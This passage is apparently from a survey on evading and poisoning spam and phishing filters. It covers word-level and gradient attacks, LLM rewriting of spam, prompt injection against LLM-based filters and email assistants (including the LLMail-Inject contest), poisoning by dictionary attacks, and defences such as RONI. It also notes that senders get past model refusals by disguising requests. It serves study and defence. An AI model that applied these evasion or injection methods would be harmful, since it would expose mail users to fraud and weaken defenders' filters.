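Getting past the filter is only useful if the message still persuades someone. Hotoğlu and colleagues concede that it is difficult to verify whether an altered email is still spam. Their strongest attacks remove or garble the words that the filter associates with spam, and in an advertisement these are often the words that describe the offer. Replacing words with synonyms keeps most of the meaning, but it was the least effective change in the table. The study did not measure whether anyone would respond to the altered messages.

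A bulk advertiser might profit from even a badly damaged message. If the count of missed spam is right, the unknown-token attack got 77 times as many messages past the LSTM as before, so the spammer would sell more if each delivered message sold more than 1/77 as much as an undamaged one. With synonyms, nearly six times as many messages got through, which raises that threshold to about a sixth. But a fraudster needs the recipient's trust, and a false invoice with stray letters in "payment" would probably lose it.

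An attacker can check that a message keeps its meaning while revising it to pass the filter. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) used language models to revise each message for up to eight rounds, with another model checking that the new version resembled the original. After each round, the attacker learned only whether the target filter, itself a language model, still classified the message as spam. On two sets of spam, the attack succeeded for 47% and 52% of messages against GPT-4o and for 61% and 64% against Llama-3-70B. Many attempts succeeded in the first round, before any feedback, so testing messages on the filter explains only part of these success rates.

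The similarity check was not always reliable. A simpler version of the attack seemed to do better against Llama, with success rates of about 75%, but Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that many of the messages contained only fragments of the original. The Llama model that checked similarity had still given these messages high scores.

Running the main attack with GPT-4o cost $0.07 per message. The Storm pharmacy campaign could have supported a cost of $4 per million messages sent. At that rate, a spammer would have to send each rewritten message about 17,500 times to cover the cost of the attack.

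### Using the filter's gradient, or a copy of the filter

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which is how much the spam score changes with a small change in each feature, instead of testing words one by one. In a linear filter, the gradient is the list of word weights, so the best attack is to add the strongest good words. In a neural filter, the gradient depends on the message, so the attacker recalculates it after every small step. In projected gradient descent, a standard form of this attack, the attacker also moves the message back within a set distance of the original after each step.

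These steps work well on images, where a pixel can become slightly darker. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so the calculation usually produces numbers that don't correspond to any real text. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that translated the numbers back into words to put in the message. The study's altered spam got past machine-learning classifiers more than 90% of the time. That figure is best treated as an upper limit because the attack was white-box.

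An outsider may be able to copy the filter. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes how this could happen to Proofpoint, a commercial email filter. Proofpoint put its scores in email headers, and an attacker who collected enough scores could train a copy of the model. The attacker could then study the copy to write malicious emails that got better scores from the original.

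Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) notes that customers commonly use the copied engine together with a separate scoring service. A message that scores well on the copy may therefore still be stopped. Still, the case shows that a commercial product can leak detailed feedback, and that an attacker who has collected enough scores can do the rest of the testing in private.

### Giving testers less information

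The simplest remedy for a leak like Proofpoint's is to keep scores out of headers that outsiders can read. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), which concerns classifiers in general, describes attacks that use scores as generally stronger than those that use only decisions. Withholding scores would stop an attacker from measuring words as Hotoğlu and colleagues did, but not from using First-N, which needs only the filter's decision. A mail service can hardly hide that decision from its users, who can see which folder their mail is in.

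Keeping the model secret doesn't stop attackers from testing against it either, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which studies the model that helps Gmail decide how to scan attachments.

Delaying the filter's answer slows some attacks more than others. Once the attacker has the barely blocked message that First-N needs, they can send thousands of candidate words at once, each in its own message, so a one-day delay adds about a day in total. The search for the smallest change slows down more because many of its tests depend on earlier results. A delay also gives the filter time to retrain, after which the barely blocked message may no longer be near the threshold.

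A filter could also give wrong answers on purpose. Lowd and Meek argue that this would defeat their algorithms as written but wouldn't work in general, because the attacker can repeat each test and take the majority result. Suppose the filter gives a random wrong answer 10% of the time. With five repetitions, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, so the attacker needs about five times as many tests, while the filter misclassifies a tenth of everyone's mail. Adding errors only near the threshold does less harm to ordinary mail, but the attacker can then infer from inconsistent answers that the threshold is close. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a theoretical analysis in which the defender's best policy tended to be randomising either uniformly or not at all.

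Limiting the number of tests is more promising, at least for a company's own filter, because a stolen mailbox that receives 3,000 strange messages should attract attention. At a public email service, the attacker can open more accounts. With a limit of 50 messages per account per day, the attacker would need 62 accounts to finish an average First-N attack on the naive Bayes filter in one day, which is only a minor obstacle if accounts are free.

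The service could also look for the tests themselves, since thousands of messages that differ by one word are unusual. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) studies how to pick out such tests from ordinary traffic, again for classifiers in general. It warns that attackers may hide them among harmless queries or spread them over several accounts. To detect tests spread over several accounts, the service would have to compare messages across accounts, because each account would send too few to reveal a pattern.

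### Preparing the filter for altered text

Before classifying a message, a filter can undo many character changes by removing invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters with ordinary ones and correcting the spelling. Kulal and colleagues equipped a phishing detector with a spelling corrector that allows up to two edits per word and a program that splits words a phisher has run together. The detector reached 94.26% accuracy on mail more recent than most of its training data. They also tested it on phishing messages altered by four automated attacks and described it as resilient.

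The corrector's limit of two edits means it misses words with more changes. In an example from Hotoğlu and colleagues, inserting characters equal to 30% of a word's length turns "localhost" into "loscahblhost", which is three edits away. A higher limit would catch more of these changes but also alter more names and technical terms in ham. Spelling correction does nothing against synonyms or added good words, since these are already spelled correctly.

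The defender can also train the filter on altered messages. Kulal and colleagues cite a study in which this raised a BERT phishing classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 86.2% to 91.7%. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) trains DistilBERT on messages with random character insertions, deletions and substitutions. It also uses the gradient to change the numbers that represent each word inside the model. This is easier for the defender than for the attacker, because the defender never has to turn the changed numbers into readable text.

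Such training prepares the filter mainly for the kinds of change it includes, so an attacker who can still test messages will look for a kind it left out. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) describes an attacker who rewords a message without access to the model's internals as the most realistic threat to deployed phishing filters. Training on random misspellings prepares a filter poorly for fluent rewording.

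## Rewriting spam with a language model, and filters built on one

Rewording spam fluently used to take a person's time, but a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can now do it. These models learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and so learn how people usually phrase an invoice, a delivery notice or a reminder from the IT department. If a sender asks for a calmer version of a spam message, the model produces wording that is common in ordinary messages of that kind. The sender no longer needs a word list, a surrogate filter or a sample of the victim's mail to make spam read like ham.

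Rewriting a message lowers its spam score mainly by removing words with positive weights, whereas a good-word attack adds words with negative weights. Suppose a filter blocks any message scoring above 8, and a message scores 20 because it contains ten words with a weight of +2. A spammer who adds ham words with a weight of −0.5 needs 24 of them to get through. Replacing six of the spammy words with neutral ones lowers the score by the same 12 points and adds no padding for the reader to notice. A spammer can also replace single words with synonyms, but this fails when a word has no synonym. A language model can instead rephrase the whole sentence to avoid the word.

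The model's general knowledge, however, doesn't include the names of the victim's colleagues or the words that one person's copy of SpamBayes has learned as ham. *SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies, describes two ways for senders to work around this. They can give the model details from the victim's public social media profiles, or let it invent a plausible context. It is unclear whether invented details work as well as real ones.

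### GPT-3.5 against SpamAssassin

Josten and Weis (2024) ran an early test of this attack in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*. They took 2,399 spam messages from SpamAssassin's public collection, which is almost 20 years old, and sent the usable ones to their own test server, where SpamAssassin labelled them using its default settings. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the bodies of the blocked messages and sent those messages again.

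They did this once with the original headers, except for anonymised addresses and a new date, and once with only a few basic header lines, such as the sender, recipient, date and subject.

| | Original headers | Minimal headers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered spam sent | 2,361 | 2,091 |
| Unaltered spam that passed | 904 (38.3%) | 1,902 (91.0%) |
| Blocked spam sent again after rewriting | 1,135 | 137 |
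| Rewritten spam that passed | 107 (9.4%) | 101 (73.7%) |
| Blocked spam that passed after word-by-word replacement | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 |

The success rate of rewriting was nearly eight times as high with minimal headers, but almost the same number of rewritten messages got through in both runs. The rates differ because SpamAssassin had blocked far fewer messages with minimal headers before rewriting. It had probably blocked those messages mainly for their text, so rewriting usually removed the evidence against them. With the original headers, most of the rewritten messages stayed blocked, presumably because the headers alone were still enough evidence of spam.

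Josten and Weis also report that 95.8% of the initial spam passed. Of the 2,091 messages sent, 1,902 passed unaltered and another 101 passed after rewriting, so rewriting raised the share that passed from 91.0% to 95.8%. The same calculation for the original headers gives a rise from 38.3% to 42.8%.

The filter missed 91% of unaltered spam, so the test provides little evidence about a well-maintained one. The messages came from a local machine, so the test did not cover sender reputation. The paper describes no training of the filter. By default, SpamAssassin's Bayesian component adds nothing to the score until it has learned from at least 200 spam and 200 ham messages, so the experiment may mostly have tested SpamAssassin's hand-written rules. Josten and Weis say that the age of the mail and the choice of filter may explain the results. They sent only spam, so the test could not measure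 a false positive rate.

The comparison with word-by-word replacement is more informative because both attacks were tested on the same filter. Josten and Weis's replacement attack used a list of more than 750 spam-like words with milder alternatives, and had almost no effect. The list came from advice to marketers rather than from a filter's scores, which may be why it did worse than the synonyms Karlberger and colleagues chose with a surrogate.

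GPT-3.5 changed whole sentences but kept most of the meaning, judging by an average similarity of about 0.8 between the original and rewritten texts, where 1 means identical. Nobody checked whether readers would still respond to the rewritten offers.

Rewriting cost about 0.17 cents per message. On the Storm pharmacy campaign's budget of about $4 per million messages, a spammer would have to send each version to roughly 425 addresses to cover that cost, compared with about 17,500 for the attack by Sultana and colleagues. A bulk advertiser could therefore afford a single rewrite sent to many recipients, but not a separate one for each.

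The model's refusals were a bigger obstacle. GPT-3.5 declined roughly a fifth of the requests, and its successor GPT-4o blocked nearly 95%. This protection is limited. Chen and colleagues describe senders who disguise the purpose of a request or use models with weaker safeguards, including ones they run themselves.

### Rewritten phishing at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested commercial filters. They sent 600 phishing and 600 legitimate messages to Gmail accounts and recorded whether each landed in the inbox or the spam folder. They also tested Proofpoint, SpamAssassin and three simpler classifiers that they had trained on other mail from the same collections. They then had GPT-4o reword the subject and body of the phishing messages in two ways, once from instructions alone and once with three hand-made examples to imitate. The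 table shows how many messages each filter misclassified.

| Filter | Original phishing missed | Reworded from instructions, missed | Reworded from examples, missed | Ham blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 | 27 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 | 41–42 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 | 26 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 | 41 |
| Support vector machine | 45 | 67 | 179 | 58 |
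| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 | 46 |

(The paper's columns for correctly classified phishing and ham appear to be swapped. If so, Gmail caught 80.5% of the messages reworded from examples, and not 83.0% as the paper has it.)

Gmail missed about 2% of the original phishing and almost 20% of the version reworded from examples. On a second collection, mostly frauds promising large sums of money, Gmail missed 4 of 400 original messages, 49 reworded from instructions and 51 reworded from examples. Proofpoint missed 1, 27 and 24 respectively, so the examples didn't always help. Afane and colleagues attribute the drop in detection to replacing alarming words such as "urgent" with words that also occur in real account notices. Some suspicious words remained, since a message that asks for a password still has to mention logging in.

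The changes in these numbers are better evidence than the numbers themselves. Afane and colleagues kept the sender details in each message the same, but didn't report the reputation of the accounts or servers that sent the mail. Gmail blocked 27 of the 600 legitimate messages, a rate that would be intolerable in normal use. Something about the setup probably made all the mail look more suspicious than usual, perhaps the sending accounts or the old newsletters and discussion posts used as legitimate mail.

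Opara, Modesti and Golightly tested Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo with 63 phishing messages that GPT-4 had written from scratch. According to *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, Teesside University's summary of their 2025 study, Gmail let through 86% of the messages, Outlook 96% and Yahoo 10%. When they tested legitimate messages written by a language model, Outlook accepted all of them, but Yahoo marked between 58% and 66% as spam. Yahoo therefore seems to have blocked most of what it received, so its 90% detection rate is weak evidence of how well it recognises phishing.

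Gmail missed 86% of the phishing in this study and at most 20% in the other. The use of a language model can't explain the whole gap, because one wrote or reworded the messages in both studies. Links may explain part of it. The phishing that Afane and colleagues used came from public collections, so Gmail's filter may already have had data on its links and phrases, while AI-written phishing often contains no suspicious link, according to the Teesside summary. The sending accounts' reputations, which the summary doesn't describe, may also have differed. The summary has no figures for human-written phishing sent in the same way, so it isn't clear how many of Gmail's misses were due to GPT-4's writing.

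### How the rewriting method and the model change the result

Chen and colleagues compared ten detectors on text alone, without a mail service, so sender reputation played no part. Five came from academic papers. The other five, which they call industrial, included SpamAssassin and Rspamd, another open-source filter. They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account both missed phishing and blocked ham. It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one no better than guessing.

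Nine of the ten scored lower on messages from language models than on human-written ones. The best, an academic detector called SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The tenth rose from 0.22 to 0.27. But the human-written and machine-written messages came from different collections, which Chen and colleagues warn may account for some of the difference.

Two of their comparisons avoid this problem. In one, they rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways: mostly with synonyms, by fixed rules, and by letting the model reword them fairly freely as long as it kept the names consistent. The method alone significantly changed which messages the detectors caught. With free rewriting, the messages that SecureNet and a detector called PhishingV3 missed were about 31 to 39 percentage points less likely to mention logging in or submitting information than the ones they caught. Both detectors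 seem to rely on an explicit request, so a sender who makes the request vaguer has a better chance of getting past them, though fewer victims may then do what the sender wants.

In the other comparison, the instructions stayed the same and only the language model that wrote the phishing changed. SecureNet caught 7.4% of the messages written by a DeepSeek model. A detector based on the writing-style features that Opara and colleagues developed caught 87.8% of them, but this figure doesn't show how much ham it blocked. A filter's result against one model is therefore a poor predictor of its result against another.

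*Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a poster from June 2026, compares rewriting phishing messages with the older tactic of adding text to them. The attacker had no access to the detector's weights. Rewriting reduced detection the most. The detector caught 99.7% of unaltered messages, 99.0% with text added at the end, 95.9% with text added at the start, and 88.0% after a language model had rewritten them. Kulal and colleagues cite a study that found a larger effect, with accuracy falling from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT.

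### Language models as filters

Some filters train a language model such as BERT to classify messages, and a sender can try to poison it like any other trained classifier. Others send each message to a general model such as GPT-4o, with written instructions to judge whether it is phishing. This second kind needs no training on the victim's mail.

Filters built on a general-purpose language model are also vulnerable to rewriting. Afane and colleagues tested five such models on their collection of money frauds, again with 400 phishing and 400 legitimate messages. GPT-4 missed 1 of the original frauds and 35 of those reworded from examples, and blocked 6 legitimate messages. Google's Gemini 1.5 did worst, missing 89 of the reworded frauds and blocking 18 legitimate messages. Proofpoint, tested on the same messages, missed 24 of the reworded frauds but blocked 32 legitimate messages. The best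 language models were roughly as good as the commercial filters in this test.

False positives are a serious weakness of these filters. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on 170 legitimate English messages. Claude wrongly flagged 2.4%, GPT-4o 10.0% and Grok 24.1%. Even the lowest rate is about 6,000 times Microsoft's target of 1 in 250,000. Claude flagged 30.6% of the same messages translated into Bangla. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but an organisation that receives mail in several languages should measure the false positive rate in each.

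The defender's instructions to the model also matter a great deal. Hasan and colleagues tested Grok on mail that was one-tenth phishing, giving it either a short request to classify each message or a list of warning signs to look for. With the list, Grok caught 97.5% of the phishing, up from 65% with the short request, but only about a third of the messages it flagged were phishing, down from 71%.

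### Text addressed to the filter

Unlike a word-counting filter, a filter that follows written instructions may treat part of a sender's message as an instruction, because it receives the message and the defender's instructions together as text. The sender can exploit this by including an instruction to classify the message as safe. This is prompt injection in the strict sense, unlike the hidden newsletter text that Bertiger and Wescott reported.

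The sender has to know, or guess, that the filter uses a language model that follows instructions. They don't need the model's weights, the victim's vocabulary or a sample of the victim's mail. It helps to know which labels the filter uses, how it separates the message from its own instructions, and whether another program checks the message first. A classifier based on BERT doesn't follow instructions, so it would process any instructions in the message as ordinary text.

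Hasan and colleagues measured how well this works. They made six versions of each of 189 phishing messages that GPT-4o had reworded, adding a different kind of instruction to each version, for a total of 1,134 test messages. Separately, they added a single instruction to 1,000 phishing messages in their original wording. The table shows the share of phishing messages that each model classified as safe.

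| Model | Reworded only | Reworded, with an instruction | Original wording, with an instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 1.6% | 12.3% |

The instruction made the reworded phishing easier for GPT-4o and Claude to catch, probably because a message that claims to be safe looks suspicious. Grok's 12.3% could include phishing that Grok would have missed anyway. Hasan and colleagues give no figure for the same 1,000 messages without the instruction, so it is unclear whether the instruction helped against Grok. Their conclusion gives success rates of 10–40%, but the highest rate in their results is 12.7%, for rewording alone.

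Nobody adapted these fixed instructions to the filter. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which persistent attackers did better. The target was a simulated email assistant, not a spam filter, and participants had to write an email that made it send a message without its user's permission. They knew which defences were running and learned how far each attempt had got, but they didn't know the assistant's exact instructions. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with about 208,000 different texts. About 29,000 of these texts triggered the forbidden action, and about 3,000 of those also escaped the defences.

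Attack success rates against an assistant don't apply directly to a filter. The contest emails had to make the assistant carry out a specific action with the right details, while an attacker facing a filter only has to change one label. But a filter's operator can design it solely to label emails and ignore any other output.

The contest tested several defences that would also suit a filter:

- Marking the email's text as untrusted and telling the model not to follow instructions inside it.
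- Screening the email with a classifier trained to recognise prompt injection.
- Asking a second language model whether the email contains an attack.
- Comparing the model's internal activity before and after it reads the email, to detect whether the email has changed its task.

The classifiers caught only 60–68% of attacks, partly because ordinary emails also ask people to do things. The second language model caught 99.4%, and participants needed five to six times as many attempts to get past it as they did for the classifiers. Combining the defences reduced the success of attacks significantly further. In the second round, the organisers also blocked texts that resembled successful attacks from the first.

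These defences also flag some harmless emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues set the classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of them, but a mail service would need a far lower rate. A spam filter has one advantage over an assistant, because legitimate mail often contains requests to the reader but rarely tells a filter how to classify it. The filter could therefore treat instructions about classification as evidence of spam, though it would still need a way to protect legitimate mail that quotes these attacks, such as security newsletters. Removing invisible text before classification also removes any instructions hidden in it.

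Plain persuasion may be more dangerous to these models than hidden commands. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, tested email assistants built on recent language models, excluding attacks that tried to override the assistant's instructions. Six assistants safely handled every phishing message from old public collections. The researchers then used each assistant's responses to improve the instructions for generating new phishing. Several assistants failed to recognise most of the new messages, while others did well. Blocking prompt injection wouldn't have helped against these messages, because they read like routine requests from a colleague or supplier. The attacker needed feedback from the target to develop them.

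### Training on rewritten messages

Defenders can also use language models to produce training examples. Afane and colleagues built two training sets that combined ordinary phishing with versions reworded by GPT-4 or Llama 3, and tested three classifiers only on reworded phishing. Training on the combined data instead of ordinary phishing alone raised accuracy by 10.90% for logistic regression, 10.38% for naive Bayes and 12.86% for a support vector machine, which reached 94.40%.

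Because the test included no ham, it couldn't measure any increase in false positives that came with these gains. The training and test messages also came from similar models and similar instructions, which made the task easier than detecting spam from an unknown sender. The detectors that Chen and colleagues tested did much better against some language models than others, so a defender should train on messages from several models and keep the messages from at least one other model for testing.

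The training set also needs ham reworded by a language model, because many honest senders now use language models to write their mail. If all the reworded examples are phishing, the filter may learn to treat a language model's style as a sign of fraud. Yahoo's results with legitimate AI-written messages show how much ham a filter can misclassify when it can't tell AI-written ham from AI-written phishing. Chen and colleagues also found that persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority were more common in phishing than in ham when people wrote both, but separated the two much less well when language models wrote both. The models made the ham more persuasive too, often by a larger amount than the phishing.

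Training a filter on what the sender wants the reader to do may therefore work better than training it on the message's wording. Chen and colleagues describe a detector that uses language models to check each message for signs of manipulation and passes their answers to a simple classifier. They trained it only on traditional phishing and ham, yet it could recognise phishing written by language models. However, false and real invoices both request payment, so the filter would still need outside evidence, such as whether the bank details match those on the supplier's earlier invoices.

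## Corrupting the filter's training mail

Poisoning depends on the contamination assumption, which is that the victim will train the filter on some of the attacker's mail. In the attacks that Nelson and colleagues tested, the attacker writes the message bodies but not the headers, and the filter always trains on that mail as spam.

The attacker doesn't have to trick anyone into mislabeling the message, because when it is correctly labeled as spam, the filter counts that label against every word in it. Nelson and colleagues think poisoning could also use mail that the filter learns as ham, and they note that this could allow more powerful attacks, which put spam in the inbox.

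### The best message to have learned as spam

Suppose the attacker sends one message, a, the victim trains on it, and a legitimate message, m, then arrives. The attacker's knowledge of m is a list of probabilities, p, in which pᵢ is the probability that word i appears in m. The attacker wants the message a that gives m the highest spam score on average:

max over a of E[ Iₐ(m) ], with m drawn from p

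Here Iₐ(m) is the SpamBayes score of m after the filter has trained on a. With 100,000 possible words there are 2¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible attack messages, far too many to try. Two properties of SpamBayes make the search unnecessary:

- **Word scores don't interact.** Adding a word to the attack message raises the number of spam messages that contain that word, and no other word's score uses this number.
- **The message score never falls when a word's score rises.**

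The attacker can therefore consider each word separately. Adding a word to the attack raises m's score or leaves it unchanged if m contains the word, and has no effect otherwise, so adding words never hurts the attacker.

The second property has exceptions, but they are small enough for an attacker to ignore. They occur because SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. For example, a message with three words at 0.95 and one at 0.5 scores 0.997. If an attack raises the fourth word to 0.61, SpamBayes starts to count it, and this weak evidence dilutes the strong evidence and lowers the message score to 0.992.

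An attacker who knows nothing about m treats all words as equally likely, and the best attack message then contains every possible token. Nobody can write that message, since the tokens include every name, number and misspelling, so the dictionary attack uses a dictionary of the victim's language as a workable substitute. An attacker who knows m exactly sets pᵢ to 1 for its words and 0 for all others. The message with every token would still be optimal, but the focused attack uses a message with only m's words, which is just as effective and far shorter.

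Most attackers know something in between, such as the jargon of the victim's trade. Nelson and colleagues leave finding the best attack message of limited length to future work, but the SpamBayes formulas show what the attacker would have to weigh. The table shows how the scores of three words change when a filter trained on an invented set of 2,500 spam and 2,500 ham messages also learns attack messages containing all three.

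| Word | Ham / spam messages with the word | Score before | After 51 attack messages (1%) | After 102 attack messages (2%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 5 / 0 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Fairly rare | 40 / 2 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Common | 1,250 / 800 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The rare word changes from strong evidence of ham to strong evidence of spam, while the common word's score hardly changes. But any one rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message. An attacker who sends a full dictionary doesn't have to choose between words, but one who can send only a limited number does best with words that have a fair chance of appearing and scores that are easy to change.

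### What a dictionary did to SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a research collection whose ham comes from Enron. They split the mail into ten parts and tested the filter on each part after training it on the other nine. The attack messages had empty headers, and each contained a whole word list. One list was an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the other held the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts. The researchers also simulated the ideal attack by raising the counts of every token.

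The ideal attack quickly made the filter label all ham as spam. With the Usenet list, 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, were enough to make the filter misclassify 36% of ham, a figure that probably includes ham labelled unsure. The dictionary did significantly less damage. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the slang and common misspellings that appear only in the Usenet list. They consider the filter useless when attack messages make up 1% of the training set, whichever list the attacker used.

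The attacker's share of the training set is much larger when counted in words instead of messages. At 204 attack messages, or 2%, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the dictionary attack contained 7 times as many. This implies that an original message averaged fewer than 300 tokens and that each attack message was over 300 times as long.

In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list about this research, Mason (2008) proposed a defence that limits the number of tokens the filter learns from any one message. The attacker could respond by splitting the word list across messages. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, for example, 18 messages would carry the Usenet list once. For each word to appear in 101 spam messages, the attacker would need to send about 1,800 messages, or around 15% of the training set instead of 1%. The limit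 therefore makes the attacker send far more mail but doesn't prevent the attack. Nelson and colleagues accept that their attack messages stand out. They say an attacker could adjust the messages to evade checks on size or word distribution, but they chose not to pursue that arms race.

### The dispute over whether poisoning worked

People had argued about poisoning for years before this experiment. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) observed that opinions seemed to depend on what people were selling. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, claimed that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said it had little effect. Graham, whose own filter was Bayesian, also doubted that poisoning worked.

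They were partly arguing about different things, because "poisoning" then also covered good-word attacks. Graham's objection, from December 2002, concerned those attacks. He argued that spammers would need words unusually common in the recipient's own ham, such as friends' names or work terms, and had no way to find them. In 2006, Guillion and Graham-Cumming made the related point that each user trains a separate database of words, so a spammer can't find a single word that has the same effect on every victim.

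Both arguments are good ones against a spammer who has to pick a few words. They are weaker against the dictionary attack, which includes all ordinary vocabulary and so requires no guessing about it. Graham's argument still partly applies, since a dictionary doesn't contain the names of the victim's colleagues. That may be one reason the real word lists did less damage than the simulated list of every token.

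The earliest figures on corrupting the filter come from a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, as Graham-Cumming describes it. They added common English words to the spam in both the training and the test mail. Precision, the share of blocked messages that were actually spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming concluded from the data that the poisoned filter had become too likely to mark a message as spam.

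Stern and his colleagues suggested ignoring common words, or moving a word's score towards 0.5 if an attacker could probably guess that the user's mail contains it. Either change would have protected their filter against attacks that use common words. Against a dictionary attack, however, the second change would require the filter to discount nearly every ordinary word, because the attacker no longer has to guess which ones the user's mail contains. The filter would then have to rely on names, private jargon and headers.

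Graham-Cumming concluded in 2006 that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable". The SpamBayes result weakened the claim that it was impractical, since anyone who can send mail can easily send 101 messages. However, Mason, a co-author of the 2004 report, found the dictionary attack very similar to that earlier work and wrote that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He was only one developer, and he might never have heard about a spammer who poisoned a single company's filter. But his observation fits the economics of bulk advertising, which gave spammers little reason to spend effort on one organisation's filter.

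### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) measures how much harm a message would do before the filter learns from it. The procedure for each new message is:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail the filter already has.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
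3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with fresh samples until there are five results, and average them.
5. Leave the new message out of the training set if the average harm is large.

The small training set makes the test sensitive to a single message, which accounts for nearly 5% of the 21 training messages. One message among 10,000 would hardly change the filter.

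The researchers tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every attack message reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two figures therefore caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

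Nelson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. RONI wrongly rejected none of 120 messages, but the true rate of wrong rejections could still be as high as about 2.5%. About half of the 50 test messages were ham, and training on the worst ordinary spam message made the small filter misclassify more than a sixth of them, so the gap between harmful and harmless mail was not very wide. An attacker who split the dictionary among many messages would also reduce the harm done by each one, perhaps enough to get under the cut-off. RONI also needs a starting pool of mail with trustworthy labels, and if earlier attack messages are already in that pool, the comparison starts from a damaged filter.

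For 10,000 new messages, RONI has to train at least 50,000 small filters. This is feasible for SpamBayes, which trains by counting words, but retraining a neural network that many times would take far more computation. RONI also failed to detect the messages of a focused attack, because their damage shows up mainly in a future email that isn't among the test messages.

### Moving the thresholds

The other defence keeps the attack messages in the training set and adjusts the thresholds to compensate. Nelson and colleagues reasoned that poisoning raises the scores of spam as well as ham. If every score rises but the order stays much the same, new thresholds could still separate spam from ham.

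To find them, they train a filter on half of the training set and use it to score the other half. For any possible threshold t, they then calculate

g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

g(t) is the share of all errors at threshold t that are missed spam. It rises with t because a higher threshold misses more spam and blocks less ham. The researchers set SpamBayes' lower threshold where g is 0.05 and its upper threshold where g is 0.95. They also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which narrow the unsure band.

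In a preliminary test against dictionary attacks, the filter no longer labelled any ham as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it as unsure. However, it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail. The attack had probably pushed some ham scores so high that the upper threshold had to rise above most of the spam.

This protects someone whose main worry is losing legitimate mail. But if the email program leaves unsure messages in the inbox, the user now sees nearly all the spam, which is what an attacker who wanted the filter switched off intended. If unsure mail goes to a separate folder, the user has to search through the spam there to find legitimate mail. RONI is the better defence against dictionary attacks because it keeps the harmful mail out of the training set instead of adapting to it.

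### Teaching the filter to accept spam

An attacker who wants spam delivered can reverse the dictionary attack by getting the filter to learn attack messages as ham. SpamBayes treats spam and ham counts symmetrically, so a message learned as ham lowers the score of every word in it. For example, a word that occurs in 50 of 2,500 spam messages and in no ham has a score of 0.99. If the filter then learns as ham 51 attack messages containing that word, the score falls to 0.50 and SpamBayes ignores the word.

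An attacker who wants mail labeled as ham must make it look harmless, because a user who labels mail carefully won't call an advertisement ham. The spammer described by Barreno and colleagues sends the words of a planned advertisement in an innocent order. A spammer could also send something with no sales pitch, such as a passage from a newspaper. A user may not bother to mark it as spam, and if the filter treats whatever stays in the inbox as ham, it also learns the tokens in the sender's headers as ham. Later spam from the same sender would then be more likely to pass the filter, even if its text were quite different.

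Nelson and colleagues described two attacks in a 2008 paper and added a third, which gets spam into the victim's inbox, in *Misleading Learners* (2009). In the later paper, they describe a filter that becomes useless when the attacker controls only 1% of the spam training messages, but the figure in the 2008 paper is 1% of all training messages. If half the training set is spam, the 2009 wording would mean half as many attack messages. The 2008 figure is safer to use because that paper includes the number of messages.

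An attacker can also get more spam past a filter by sending mail that the filter learns as spam. In a naive Bayes filter, a word's weight depends on the share of spam messages that contain it. Sending many spam messages without the usual spam words lowers that share for each of those words, which makes them weaker evidence of spam.

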